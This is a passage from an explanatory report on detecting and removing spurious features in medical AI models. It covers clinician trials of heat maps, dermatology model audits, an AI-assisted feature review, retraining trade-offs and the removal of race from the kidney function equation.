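| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The harm from the biased models was far larger than the benefit from the standard model. Heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have recovered none of it. Sarah Jabbour, the first author, said a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

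The study is better evidence about output overrides than about feature vetoes. Its participants were diagnosing one patient at a time, not judging the model, and each saw only three biased predictions. Highlighted bones might be a quirk of one patient's image, but they would be hard to dismiss if they appeared in fifty patients in a row. The radiologist who found the chest drains had the advantage of reviewing many mistakes together. A hospital that puts a heat map beside every prediction should therefore not count on its clinicians to notice a spurious feature. Jabbour and colleagues did not test how well clinicians would judge a feature if somebody named it and showed it to them across many patients.

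Other trials also leave open whether heat maps help clinicians spot a faulty model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and heat maps, but the gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. The AI in that study was helpful overall, so the result does not show whether heat maps would expose a faulty one. In another of the eight, 97 clinicians rated heat maps as easy to understand and trustworthy. Those ratings are not reassuring given Jabbour and colleagues' results, because clinicians may trust an explanation that does little to protect them from a biased model.

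Counterfactual images may work better. In a third study from the review, they scored higher than two other kinds of explanation on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the 118 participants were not medical experts. Evidence is also scarce in brain imaging, where *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (2026), a survey of the field, found that researchers rarely have people evaluate the explanations their methods produce.

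### Dermatologists auditing five skin cancer models

DeGrave and colleagues gave clinicians a task much closer to judging a feature. They audited five AI models that distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes. Two were smartphone apps, and a third was an academic model with a later version approved for sale in Europe. For each model, the team trained generators to turn a photograph into two counterfactual images, one that the model scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs in random order, without knowing which image was which. They identified the image that looked more like melanoma and listed every difference they could see. The audit covered thousands of images.

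All five models responded to the darkness of the mole, and they nearly always scored darker moles as more dangerous, as a dermatologist would. The exception was ModelDerm, the academic model with the later commercial version. It scored darker moles as safer in images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument dermatologists use. It had not been trained on images of this kind. A judge who asked only whether mole color is a legitimate sign would have passed this feature, even though the model was using it in the wrong direction.

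Several models also responded to the skin around the mole, including its hair, brown spots, texture and pinkness. Darker surrounding skin pushed scores towards malignant, most noticeably in a model trained only on images of light skin. Pinker images scored as more benign in one model, DeepDerm, but more malignant in another, Scanoma.

The team confirmed the finding about pinkness by digitally shifting the color of 20,260 images and rerunning the models. The scores moved in the directions expected from the dermatologists' observations. This links the feature to the output in a way that Muhumuza and Kalenzi's tests do not. The team could not do the same for most of the other features, because no reliable technique exists for adding or removing, say, an irregular pigment pattern without changing the rest of the mole.

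Even with this much evidence, expert knowledge did not settle every case. The researchers considered reliance on lighting almost certainly undesirable. Brown spots were harder to judge. They can indicate age or past sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma, but established guidelines for diagnosing melanoma do not mention them. Hair may indicate where on the body the mole is. As with chest drains, whether the model should use these features depends partly on its purpose, and dermatologists have no special authority on that.

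Agreement with clinicians is also an imperfect standard. Of the five models, Scanoma agreed most with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked more malignant, but other models were better at identifying melanomas. A hospital that chose a model for its agreement with dermatologists could end up with a less accurate one.

The team could not audit other prominent systems because their developers declined to release the models in full. Without that access, an outside expert may have no way of finding a feature they are well qualified to judge.

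### A panel that included social scientists

Some confounders come from how a health system works, and a specialist in one organ may not recognise them. Bennett and colleagues describe a nine-member panel that reviewed the features found in the Google project. It consisted of a radiologist, an ophthalmologist, a researcher who studies how people use medical devices, two social scientists trained in epidemiology, and four AI researchers.

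The panel worked in four phases. First, the clinicians and AI researchers described each visual change in plain language and suggested a medical explanation. The other three experts then looked for evidence for and against that explanation and wrote questions about the data, the setting in which staff had collected it, and the statistics. Next, the whole panel discussed the questions and proposed reasons why the feature helped the model. Finally, the panel agreed on one of four verdicts:

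- a known association
- a known association that may need more statistical work
- a new association that needs investigation
- a strong likelihood of confounding or other bias, with further investigation highly recommended.

The eye makeup finding shows what the extra members contributed. The clinicians suggested that the model was using eyeliner as a clue to sex, because women are more likely to wear it and menstruation can cause anemia. The other experts asked whether something else might be linked to both eyeliner and anemia, and whether the people in the dataset were typical. The panel then considered ways to check, such as testing whether the association still held among women alone, which a developer could do.

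Another finding came from a model that predicted a patient's race from a chest X-ray. The model was less likely to predict that a patient was Black when the upper lungs were larger. One clinician pointed out that COPD enlarges the lungs and is more common in White populations. After discussion, the panel decided that the finding was probably confounded, because Black patients are less likely to be screened for COPD or diagnosed with it. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A missed diagnosis does not change lung size, although unequal access to care could affect whose X-rays end up in a dataset.

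Nobody has tested whether the panel's verdicts were correct. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that each hypothesis needs further research and that the data to check some may not exist. Lang and colleagues write that technical or clinical experts alone would probably not have identified some of the associations, but neither paper compares the panel with a clinicians-only group. The study therefore supports only the claim that a mixed panel can come up with more explanations to test.

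The panel was also less independent than its range of disciplines suggests. All nine members did the work at Google, which funded the study. The panel relied on the AI researchers to explain the model and answer questions about the data, so a developer that left something out could influence the verdict. The organisers did not recruit for particular life experience, and they write that it would have been prudent to seek out Black panelists who had experienced racism. UC Davis Health's *Why human review is key to the success of AI in health* (2026), which appears to cover the journal version of the study, reports that the researchers recommend adding community members and patient advocates.

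None of the four verdicts is an instruction to remove a feature. Even the most critical one is that more investigation is needed, so someone else would have to decide what to do with a model that hospitals were already using.

### An AI agent and the chest drains

Panels and audits take a lot of expert time, and a sparse autoencoder can produce thousands of features. In November 2026, Fel and colleagues, at the AI company Goodfire, reported trying to use Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose AI model from Anthropic, to judge features instead. They used the chest drain problem, where the right answer is well known.

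The researchers first built a training set of 1,152 CheXpert X-rays, each from a different patient, in which the shortcut worked perfectly. Half showed both a collapsed lung and a chest drain, and half showed neither, so the images gave a model no basis for learning to use the lung rather than the drain. The classifier consisted of RAD-DINO, which they left unchanged, and a simple final step that turned its numbers into a prediction.

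The researchers selected the 120 features of a sparse autoencoder, out of 12,288, that best separated the two halves of the training set. For each one, Claude saw a strip of the five X-rays in which the feature was most active, with the active areas highlighted. It wrote a short description of the feature and rated how spurious it was on a scale from 0 to 10. It did not see any drain labels, or whether the feature was associated with collapsed lungs or with their absence.

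The team gave Claude two sets of instructions. In the first, they said that every collapsed lung in the data came with a drain and asked how specifically each feature marked a tube or line. In the second, they did not mention drains and asked for anything that might occur alongside a collapsed lung in the data without itself being evidence of one, such as medical devices, image borders or text. The first set yielded 24 high-scoring features and the second 38, with 18 in both. With the second set, Claude picked out drains as well as heart monitor electrodes, text printed on the image and the black strip at its edge.

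The researchers then used the selected features to identify which patterns in RAD-DINO's numbers corresponded to the spurious cues, and retrained the final step with a penalty for relying on them. They tested the result on 100 patients, 25 for each combination of collapsed lung and drain. After ordinary training, accuracy in the worst-performing group was 33.3%. Training on a balanced set, in which drains were equally common in patients with and without a collapsed lung, raised it to 56.0%. Several Claude-guided versions of the correction matched or exceeded 56.0%.

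This result is encouraging, but each group had only 25 patients. One patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points, and the gap between 33.3% and 56.0% is about six patients. The 95% confidence interval for 14 correct answers out of 25 (56%) runs from roughly 37% to 73%. The researchers averaged over three training runs, which reduces the effect of chance in training but not in which patients were in the test. A lead of a few points over balanced training could easily be chance. Flipping a coin would get about half of every group right, so 56% is only slightly better than guessing. The corrected models relied less on drains, but these results don't show that they were good at finding collapsed lungs.

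The process also depended on drain labels more than the word "autonomous" in the paper suggests. Claude's scores did not use them, but the researchers did when they assembled 600 further X-rays to locate the spurious patterns, with 150 for each combination of collapsed lung and drain status. They compared the images in which Claude's chosen features were most active with those in which they were least active, separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. Without the balancing, this comparison could have failed. In the 1,152 training images, for example, every collapsed lung came with a drain, so there would have been no patients with a collapsed lung and no drain to compare. The team also used a validation set balanced by drain labels to choose the strength of the penalty and other settings.

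A hospital or developer facing an unknown shortcut would not have those labels. It might not need them if the shortcut were imperfect, as shortcuts usually are. In the NIH images, for example, some patients with a collapsed lung had no drain, which would provide some natural contrast. Fel and colleagues did not test whether their method works under those conditions.

The experiment was also a fairly easy test of judgement, because chest drains are visible and researchers have written about this shortcut since 2019. No radiologist scored the same 120 features, so nobody knows how often Claude was right about the less obvious ones. The people who wrote the instructions had settled the hardest part by telling Claude that the model's purpose was to detect a collapsed lung and that anything other than direct evidence of one counted as spurious. Claude applied that standard to 120 features without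 tiring, which would be useful to any of the human judges.

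## Removing a feature, and what else changes when it goes

How hard it is to remove a spurious feature depends on the kind of model. In the most readable models, a feature appears as a curve on a screen that a physician can redraw in minutes. In a deep network, the numbers that represent the feature usually also represent signs of disease, so removing it can change the scores of patients whose images never showed the feature.

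### Redrawing a curve: the asthma case

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that estimated patients' risk of dying from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than those without it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) suggests that patients with asthma had received earlier and more intensive care, so more of them survived. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could deny patients with asthma the prompt treatment that had been saving them.

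The link between asthma and survival was real, and it could hold at any hospital that treats patients with asthma promptly. Testing the model at other hospitals might therefore not expose the problem, and removing the link could make the model less accurate on past cases. The link is dangerous only when a hospital uses the model's predictions to decide who gets the prompt treatment that produced the link.

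The model is a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

The score is in log odds, which convert to a probability. In an invented example, the baseline is −2.0, a patient's age adds 0.5 and asthma subtracts 0.3. The total is −1.8, a 14% risk of death. Setting asthma's contribution to zero gives −1.5, or 18%, and no other contribution changes.

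Wang, Caruana and colleagues built GAM Changer, a tool that displays each feature's contribution as a curve or bar chart in a web browser. The user can select part of a curve and flatten, smooth or delete it. The team deleted asthma's contribution, so the model now treats the condition as neutral. They call this edit conservative because one could argue that asthma should raise the risk.

Even small edits can make some predictions worse. The same model's predicted risk dropped abruptly after age 100, to the level of patients about 30 years younger. The team raised it to match the risk for slightly younger patients. Accuracy on 5,000 patients fell by only 0.0004, but the model now raised false alarms for two of the 28 patients affected. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, who live longer on average.

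Clinicians can use this method themselves. A machine-learning researcher edited the pneumonia model while discussing it with a physician on a video call, but a physician edited a second model, which predicts whether a child needs treatment for sepsis. That model's predicted risk dipped between 103 and 104°F. The physician suspected that doctors had delayed treatment while waiting to see whether fever medicine worked, and flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate the risk to sick children.

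Some of the physician's edits reflected a preference about which errors to accept more than medical knowledge. Very low blood pressure readings were rare and often measurement mistakes, but the physician raised their predicted risk, preferring false alarms to missed sepsis, where another physician might choose differently. One data scientist who tried GAM Changer on a loan model worried that anyone could add "whatever relationship they want". The tool records every edit, lets users undo it and makes them review all changes before saving. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these safeguards cannot rule out harmful edits.

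Redrawing a curve works for inputs that mean something on their own, such as age or temperature, but it would not help with the individual pixels of an X-ray. Redrawing the asthma curve may also leave the same misleading pattern in the curve for a related input, such as inhalers, if the records list them.

### Correcting a concept for one patient

Clinicians can also correct the findings that a concept bottleneck model uses to compute its diagnosis. When Ma and Gilhuijs simulated perfect corrections, AUROC rose by 0.139 for lung nodules but by only 0.011 for breast masses and 0.034 for breast calcifications.

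The large gain for nodules might be smaller if measured against biopsy results. In that dataset, both the correct findings and the label "malignant" came from radiologists' ratings, so corrected findings would naturally agree with the diagnosis.

Correcting a finding affects only one patient, but a developer could veto the finding for every patient. The model's last step gives each finding a fixed weight, and setting that weight to zero would stop the step from using the finding. This works only for findings on the model's list, which would not normally include a hospital's metal token. The network could still use the token to estimate a finding that is on the list.

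### Suppressing a feature at prediction time

A developer can also leave a trained network as it is and alter its internal activity each time it makes a prediction. At a given layer, that activity is a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. Researchers collect images with and without the token and estimate the direction in which the token moves the point. For each new image, software then replaces the amount of activity in that direction with the average for images without the token:

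a′ = a − v vᵀ(a − m)

Here *a* is the original activity, *v* is the token's direction (with length 1), *m* is the average activity without the token and *a′* is the result.

The method assumes that every other feature lies at a right angle to the token's direction, which Bareeva and colleagues show is often untrue. Their example is a network that wrongly uses hurdles to recognise horses. Hurdles have stripes, so suppressing the hurdle feature also weakens the network's response to stripes, which it needs to tell zebras from horses.

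Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the token's direction is (1, 0) and the direction for a genuine sign of pneumonia is (0.6, 0.8). For a patient with the sign at strength 5 and no token, the model's activity is (3, 4). If the average activity without the token is (0, 0), suppression changes this to (0, 4). The measured strength of the genuine sign then falls from 5 to 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, a loss of 36%, even though the token was not in the image.

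The estimated direction may also be wrong. Bareeva and colleagues estimated the direction for light reflections in skin images and compared it with the actual change inside the network when they added a reflection. An estimate from ordinary examples had a similarity of 0.47 to the actual change, where 1 is a perfect match. Using pairs of images that differed only in the reflection raised the similarity to 0.62.

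One remedy is to suppress the feature only in some images, such as those where a detector finds it. Other images keep their original scores, but the feature will still affect the prediction in any image where the detector misses it.

To compare the two approaches, Pahde and colleagues inserted an artificial marker into one class in each of three datasets, then tested the corrected networks on clean images and on images with the marker added.

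| Planted marker | Always suppressed, clean images | Suppressed only when detected, clean images | Suppressed only when detected, marker added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle, skin images | 82% | 87% | 60% |
| Timestamp, endoscopy images | 83% | 97% | 92% |
| Extra brightness, chest X-rays | 72% | 81% | 76% |

Conditional suppression was more accurate on clean images in all three datasets, but it did not fully solve the problem. Adding the circle still cut accuracy by 27 percentage points (last column), although some of that loss may be because the circle covers part of the picture.

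This method takes little compute, is easy to reverse, and does not need the full training set. But it needs access to the network's internal activity. Developers have this access, and so do hospitals that run an open model on their own computers, but hospitals that receive only scores from a vendor do not.

### Retraining the model

Retraining is harder but lets the network learn to use other evidence. The most direct way to do it is to remove or alter the images that show the feature, then train again. Pahde and colleagues note that this requires the full training set, can be expensive and may discard useful information.

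A developer can instead continue training the existing model, which is called fine-tuning, with a penalty for using the feature:

quantity to minimise = prediction error + λ × (sensitivity to the feature)²

Sensitivity is how much the prediction changes when the feature changes slightly, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes it. If λ is too small, the model keeps using the feature, and if it is too large, the model may lose accuracy for a small further reduction in its dependence on the feature. Choosing λ is therefore partly a decision about which errors to accept.

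To penalise a feature, the developer has to specify it to the software. People can mark a token's position in each image, but extra brightness has no position, so the developer has to estimate the direction that represents it inside the network. The Reveal2Revise procedure, which Pahde and colleagues extended, reduces the labelling work. It estimates a direction from a few examples and ranks the other images by how strongly they show the feature. People then check the highest-ranked images, which are used to improve the estimate. The ranking also found images with rulers and pacemakers that the original labels had missed.

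Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, reduced the expert's role to writing a single rule, such as "never focus on rulers". They first expressed a network's activity in terms of 12 clinical and five confounding named concepts, defining each with 70 images that showed it and 70 that didn't. The training software then used the rule to penalise the chosen concept across the whole dataset. A dermatologist could write such a rule, but someone with access to the model has to run the training.

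The most striking result came from a dataset in which every melanoma in the training images had dark corners. After the correction, accuracy on melanomas in the test images rose from 23.48% to 84.95%, and accuracy on all test images rose from about 61% to 83%. Since half the test images showed melanomas, these figures imply that accuracy on benign moles fell from roughly 98% to 81%. The original model had classified most images as benign, so the correction was probably an improvement overall, but it would send many more healthy people for further tests.

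The benefit varied between features. Penalising rulers raised overall accuracy from 77.9% to 80.4%, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs. Yan and colleagues also point out that removing a confounder may not improve test results if the test images also contain it.

AI models can take over some of the marking. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for correcting models such as one that had learned to use a hospital tag in knee X-rays. An expert writes one description of how to recognise each condition. A general-purpose AI model then examines the areas that most influenced the knee model and rejects any that don't fit the description. Further training penalises the knee model for relying on the rejected areas. To save work, the method checks only the images on which the knee model is most confident, on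 the assumption that shortcuts are easier to learn than real signs and produce more confident predictions.

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, gave an AI model the judging as well. They worked with language models that read intensive care discharge notes and predict whether the patient will die within 30 days of leaving the hospital. Notes contain templates, separators and standard phrases that may predict death without describing the patient. The method, called CAST, has three steps:

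1. A sparse autoencoder splits the model's activity into features.
2. A second AI model reads the ten passages where each feature is most active. A feature goes on the removal list only if three separate runs all classify it as a formatting or de-identification artifact unrelated to death.
3. During fine-tuning, software subtracts the listed features from the activity at one layer, and the later layers learn to predict without them.

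CAST raised AUROC in five of eight comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning, by 0.006 to 0.026, and lowered it in the other three, by at most 0.003. Deleting the suspect text from the notes before training was less reliable, raising AUROC in one of four comparisons and lowering it in the other three. When Mu and Chen removed an equal number of features related to death, performance fell, so the gain depended on which features were removed.

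No clinician checked the removal list. Agreement between three runs of one AI model shows that the model is consistent, but it could still make the same mistake three times. All the notes came from one institution, so the test could not show whether the model would do better at a hospital with different templates.

The features that CAST kept also require judgement. Mentions of palliative care were among those that most increased the predicted risk of death. Doctors often order palliative care because they already expect a patient to die, so a mention of it, like a chest drain, does little to help find patients whose danger nobody has noticed.

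A developer can use all of these retraining methods. A hospital with its own data scientists can too, if it has the network and suitable cases. Some networks are publicly available, such as the language models Mu and Chen started from. For a closed commercial product, the hospital would have to ask the developer to do the retraining.

### No longer using a feature, and no longer encoding it

A model encodes a chest drain if someone can tell from its internal activity whether the X-ray shows one. Researchers test for this by training a small separate classifier, called a probe, to detect the drain from that activity. The model uses the drain if changing only the drain changes the score. Researchers test for this by editing the image or the activity and comparing the scores.

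A feature veto requires only that the model stop using the drain. The network can still encode it, which lets the developer identify X-rays with drains and check performance on them separately. But the feature may come back into use if someone later retrains the final step or builds another diagnostic model on the same network.

Fel and colleagues used pictures of birds to compare stopping a network from using a feature with erasing the feature from the network. In the training pictures, landbirds always appeared against land and waterbirds against water. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%, and penalizing the network for using the background raised it to between 93% and 97.7%. Some of the penalties left the background easy to detect inside the network, while others largely erased it.

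A feature that seems gone can also persist in another form. When the researchers applied an erasure method at a middle layer, a simple probe could barely detect the background there, but a more flexible probe still detected it almost perfectly. Two layers later, simple probes could detect it again. A single failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is gone, and a developer should also test whether the scores still depend on it.

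### Predictions fixed and predictions broken

A correction can fix some wrong predictions and break others that were right. Because most models are right much more often than they are wrong, breaking a small share of the right predictions can outweigh fixing a large share of the wrong ones.

In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) gave a language model hospital discharge notes and asked whether each patient had a particular disease, covering 16 diseases in all. The question stated the patient's gender. Changing only that word changed 9.7% of the answers about gout and 53.5% of those about hypertension.

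The method tracks which answer the model favors from one layer to the next. If an early preference grows by the last layer, the method pushes the answer further that way. If an early preference for "yes" does not grow, the method pushes the answer towards "no". Otherwise it leaves the answer alone. It never identifies the feature behind an error, so it is not strictly a feature veto. After the correction, changing the gender still changed 38.0% of the answers about hypertension.

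Overall, the method fixed 17.7% of wrong answers and broke 1.3% of right ones. The table applies those rates to 10,000 patients.

| Error rate before correction | Wrong predictions fixed | Right predictions broken | Change in total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 177 | 117 | 60 fewer |
| 7% | 124 | 121 | 3 fewer |
| 5% | 89 | 124 | 35 more |

The two effects balance when 17.7% of the errors equals 1.3% of the correct predictions:

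break-even error rate = 1.3 ÷ (17.7 + 1.3) ≈ 6.8%

The same correction could therefore help a hospital where the model makes many mistakes and harm one where it makes few. Even at a 10% error rate, 117 patients would get a wrong answer where the old model had given a right one, which raises a question of liability.

This calculation assumes the two rates stay the same as the error rate changes, but both rates varied widely between diseases. The last column repeats the break-even calculation for four of the diseases.

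| Disease | Wrong predictions fixed | Right predictions broken | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 39.3% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Hypertension | 27.3% | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| Atherosclerotic heart disease | 5.1% | 3.4% | 40% |
| Venous insufficiency | 4.0% | 5.4% | 57% |

For five of the 16 diseases, including the last two in the table, the method introduced more errors than it corrected. A hospital could limit the method to the diseases where it helps, but would need enough labeled local cases to identify them.

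The strength of the correction matters too. Doubling it fixed more errors (29.7%) but also broke more correct answers (4.3%), and the net gain fell from 201 predictions to 21. Fix rates alone can be misleading. Asking the model to reason step by step fixed 35.7% of its errors, twice as many as Sakib and colleagues' method, but broke 47.5% of its correct answers.

These totals count every error equally. A correction that removes 100 false alarms but makes the model miss 50 cancers it previously detected reduces the number of errors but could lead to more deaths. Someone with clinical knowledge has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed case.

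### Uneven effects across groups

Removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy for some groups of patients and raise it for others. Fereshte Khani and Percy Liang showed this in their 2021 paper *Removing Spurious Features Can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, which analysed linear models with more adjustable weights than training examples. Many sets of weights fit such data perfectly. Training tends to find the set with the smallest weights, and removing a feature changes which set that is.

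In an invented example, three lung findings, A, B and C, each add 2 points to a patient's true risk. The image gets 1 unit brighter with A, 2 units brighter with B and 2 units darker with C. Every patient in the training data has only finding A. If the model can use brightness, the smallest weights that fit these patients are 1 point for finding A and 1 point for each unit of brightness. Without brightness, the model has to give 2 points to finding A.

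| Patient's finding | True risk | Model with brightness | Model without brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Removing brightness lowers the error for patients with C from 4 points to 2, but raises it for patients with B from 0 to 2. The models with and without brightness perform equally well on patients like those in the training data, so a test on such patients would not reveal the difference.

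Khani and Liang found that removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even when the feature is equally common with each label in the training data. Removal can also make a model rely more on other spurious features. They observed similar effects in more complex models of faces and online comments. They did not test clinical models, so their results don't show how often these problems occur in medicine.

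Removing a feature can help one group without harming another. Yan and colleagues penalised a skin disease model for using dark skin as a cue. On a separate set of photographs, AUROC rose from 0.579 to 0.600 for the darkest skin tones and slightly for light and medium tones. The gain for the darkest tones was somewhat larger than the variation between the original model's training runs, but the other two gains were smaller. The model remained least accurate on dark skin.

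### Tests before a corrected model goes into use

The developer should compare the old and corrected models on the same patients, using cases that played no part in the correction. Good overall accuracy is not enough. The comparison should include these tests:

- **Dependence on the feature.** Add the token to images without it and remove it from images with it. The corrected model's score should hardly change. Adding a patch of similar size elsewhere helps separate the effect of the token from the effect of editing the image.
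- **The patients the old model failed.** Measure accuracy separately for each combination of disease and feature, such as collapsed lungs without a drain. This usually requires someone to label the feature by hand.
- **Fixed and broken predictions.** Count them separately for each disease, and separate missed cases from false alarms. Clinicians should review the broken predictions, since a few serious ones may outweigh many minor fixes.
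- **Other groups.** Compare results by sex, age, ethnicity and hospital department. Mu and Chen call for checks of this kind, along with expert review of the removal list, because features that look like artifacts may carry valid clinical information or vary with patients' demographics.
- **New shortcuts.** Repeat the search for suspect features on the corrected model, which may now depend more on another one.
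- **Other hospitals.** Include sites where the token is absent or has a different relationship with the disease.
- **Alarm thresholds.** Removing a feature shifts scores, so an old threshold may produce too many alarms or miss more patients. Each hospital should check the number of alarms and the positive predictive value before switching.
- **Live cases.** Run the corrected model in the background on current patients without showing its results to staff, and compare it with the version in use.

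These tests need enough patients to detect uncommon harm. If a correction breaks none of 300 previously correct predictions, the true rate of broken predictions could still be about 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). For a model that was right about 9,000 of 10,000 patients, that would be about 90 newly wrong predictions. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 previously correct predictions with none broken, and that many for each patient group that needs separate assurance. A single hospital may not have that many cases of a rare disease, so it would have to pool results with others or rely on the developer's tests.

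## How race was taken out of the kidney function equation

Between 2016 and 2024, American kidney specialists, laboratories and transplant hospitals vetoed the use of race as a feature in a clinical model, a one-line formula that estimates kidney function. The process ran from the first objection to compensating some of the patients affected. Researchers had measured kidney function directly in thousands of people, so they could check how removing race changed the formula's errors in each group.

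### A coefficient fitted to data

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, in milliliters for a body of standard size. Measuring it directly takes an infusion and carefully timed samples, so laboratories normally estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. In 2009, a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published an equation for this estimate, the eGFR. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL, it is:

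eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if he is Black

The 1.159 multiplier came from a regression on pooled studies. On average, Black participants had a measured GFR 15.9% higher than other participants of the same age and sex with the same creatinine. The developers treated race as a stand-in for factors outside the kidneys that affect creatinine, mainly muscle mass.

Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023), in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, give several reasons to doubt this. The studies behind the claim about muscle had serious flaws. Many of the Black participants came from one study that included no people with diabetes and in which nearly half the participants had incomes below $15,000 a year. The coefficient also performed poorly in African countries and among people of African ancestry in Europe, which is hard to explain if it reflects a biological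 trait that Black people share. In this way race resembled the hospital markers in X-ray models, which predicted well in the developers' data and poorly elsewhere.

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5 mg/dL, the equation gives an eGFR of about 17.9 if he is not Black (141 × 0.1936 × 0.656) and about 20.8 if he is (17.9 × 1.159). In the United States, people with advanced kidney disease can start to gain waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls to about 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. The same blood result would therefore qualify him only if he is not Black. A Black man of 60 would not qualify until his creatinine rose to about 3.6, while other men his age would qualify at about 3.2.

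### Hospitals that acted alone

The first objection came from students. In 2016, Cameron Nutt and other members of a racial justice group at Harvard Medical School asked their professor, the nephrologist Melanie Hoenig, why the formula raised kidney function estimates for the racial group most at risk of kidney disease. According to the magazine of Brigham and Women's Hospital, Hoenig arranged meetings with other nephrologists and with the pathologists who ran the laboratory at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The hospital stopped reporting the higher values in March 2017. Titus reports in a magazine for pathologists that the hospital's transplant team had already begun using the lower number for all patients on 1 January, without waiting for the computer system.

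The laboratory at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital dropped the race label in October 2019. It reported two values, one with the coefficient and one without, and described them in terms of muscle mass. Neil Powe, the hospital's chief of medicine, told CAP Today (2021) that a very small group had lobbied the laboratory "unbeknownst to others". The hospital later planned to bring back race-based reporting, and four clinicians started a petition against the plan, according to MDedge's *Dropping race-based eGFR adjustment gains traction in U.S.*

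Two large health systems, UW Medicine in Seattle and Mass General Brigham in Boston, dropped the coefficient in June 2020. Undark's *Can an Equation to Help Determine Kidney Health Be Racist?* describes petitions that also circulated at many medical schools that year, after the murder of George Floyd. Each institution could act alone because its laboratory only had to leave out one multiplication. The drawback was that the same patient could get different results at different hospitals. A Black man of 60 with a creatinine of 3.5 would have had an eGFR of 17.9 at Beth Israel and 20.8 at a hospital that still used the coefficient.

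### The task force's choice

In July 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force that included kidney specialists, pharmacists, geneticists, statisticians and laboratory experts. It also heard from patients and trainees. In March 2021, while the task force was still at work, the two societies declared that race modifiers should not be in the equations (National Kidney Foundation, *Removing Race from Estimates of Kidney Function*, 2021). To choose a replacement, the task force identified 26 approaches, narrowed them to five, and compared these on accuracy, practicality and consequences for patients.

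In September 2021, it recommended a refitted equation. CKD-EPI had gone back to the data on 8,254 people behind the 2009 equation and run the regression again without race, which changed all the other numbers slightly. For the same group of men, the new equation is:

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

The man with a creatinine of 3.5 now gets 142 × 0.1960 × 0.689 ≈ 19.2, whatever his race, and qualifies for waiting time.

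The researchers tested the old and new equations on 4,050 other people with directly measured GFR, 579 of them Black. In the table, a plus sign means the equation typically overestimated kidney function.

| Equation | Median error, Black participants | Median error, others | Within 30% of measured GFR, Black participants | Within 30%, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
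| 2009, coefficient deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| 2021 refit | −3.6 | +3.9 | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| 2021 refit with cystatin C | −0.1 | +2.9 | 90.5% | 90.8% |

Deleting the coefficient, as Beth Israel had done, nearly doubled the typical error for Black patients and reversed its direction. Refitting the equation without race halved that error but introduced an error for everyone else about as large as the one that remained. The gap between the two groups' errors grew from about 3 points under the old equation to between 7 and 8 points under both race-free versions.

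How the refit divided the error between groups depended on the share of Black participants in the data, which was 31.5%. When the researchers varied that share, the error moved from one group to the other while the gap stayed the same. Choosing the refit therefore meant accepting a less accurate estimate for some patients in order to stop treating race as biology. Cynthia Delgado, who led the task force with Powe, said in *National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology Release New Way* (2021) that the approach "balanced social justice with scientific rigor". The task force also recommended wider use of cystatin C, a second blood marker, which shrank the gap to about 3 points without using race.

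The task force that judged the new equation was not fully independent of its developers, four of whom were members. The two societies could not compel laboratories to switch, although anti-discrimination law gives US hospitals duties of their own. They could, however, make switching easy. Tufts Medicine's *Implementation of 2021 CKD EPI Equations* (2023) sets out the formula for any laboratory to program into its own system. Even so, McGovern (2026) reports in *From Equation to Equity* that health systems have adopted the equation unevenly.

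*CYSTATIN C* reports that the federation of European laboratories still supports the 2009 equation without separate values for Black patients, partly because Black people make up a smaller share of Europe's population. The man of 60 would have an eGFR of 17.9 under the European advice and 19.2 under the American.

### Giving back waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the US transplant system, had the authority to bar transplant programs from using race-based estimates, which the two societies lacked. It did so from 27 July 2022, according to an OPTN briefing paper. The ban helped new candidates but not Black patients already on the list who had started their wait late.

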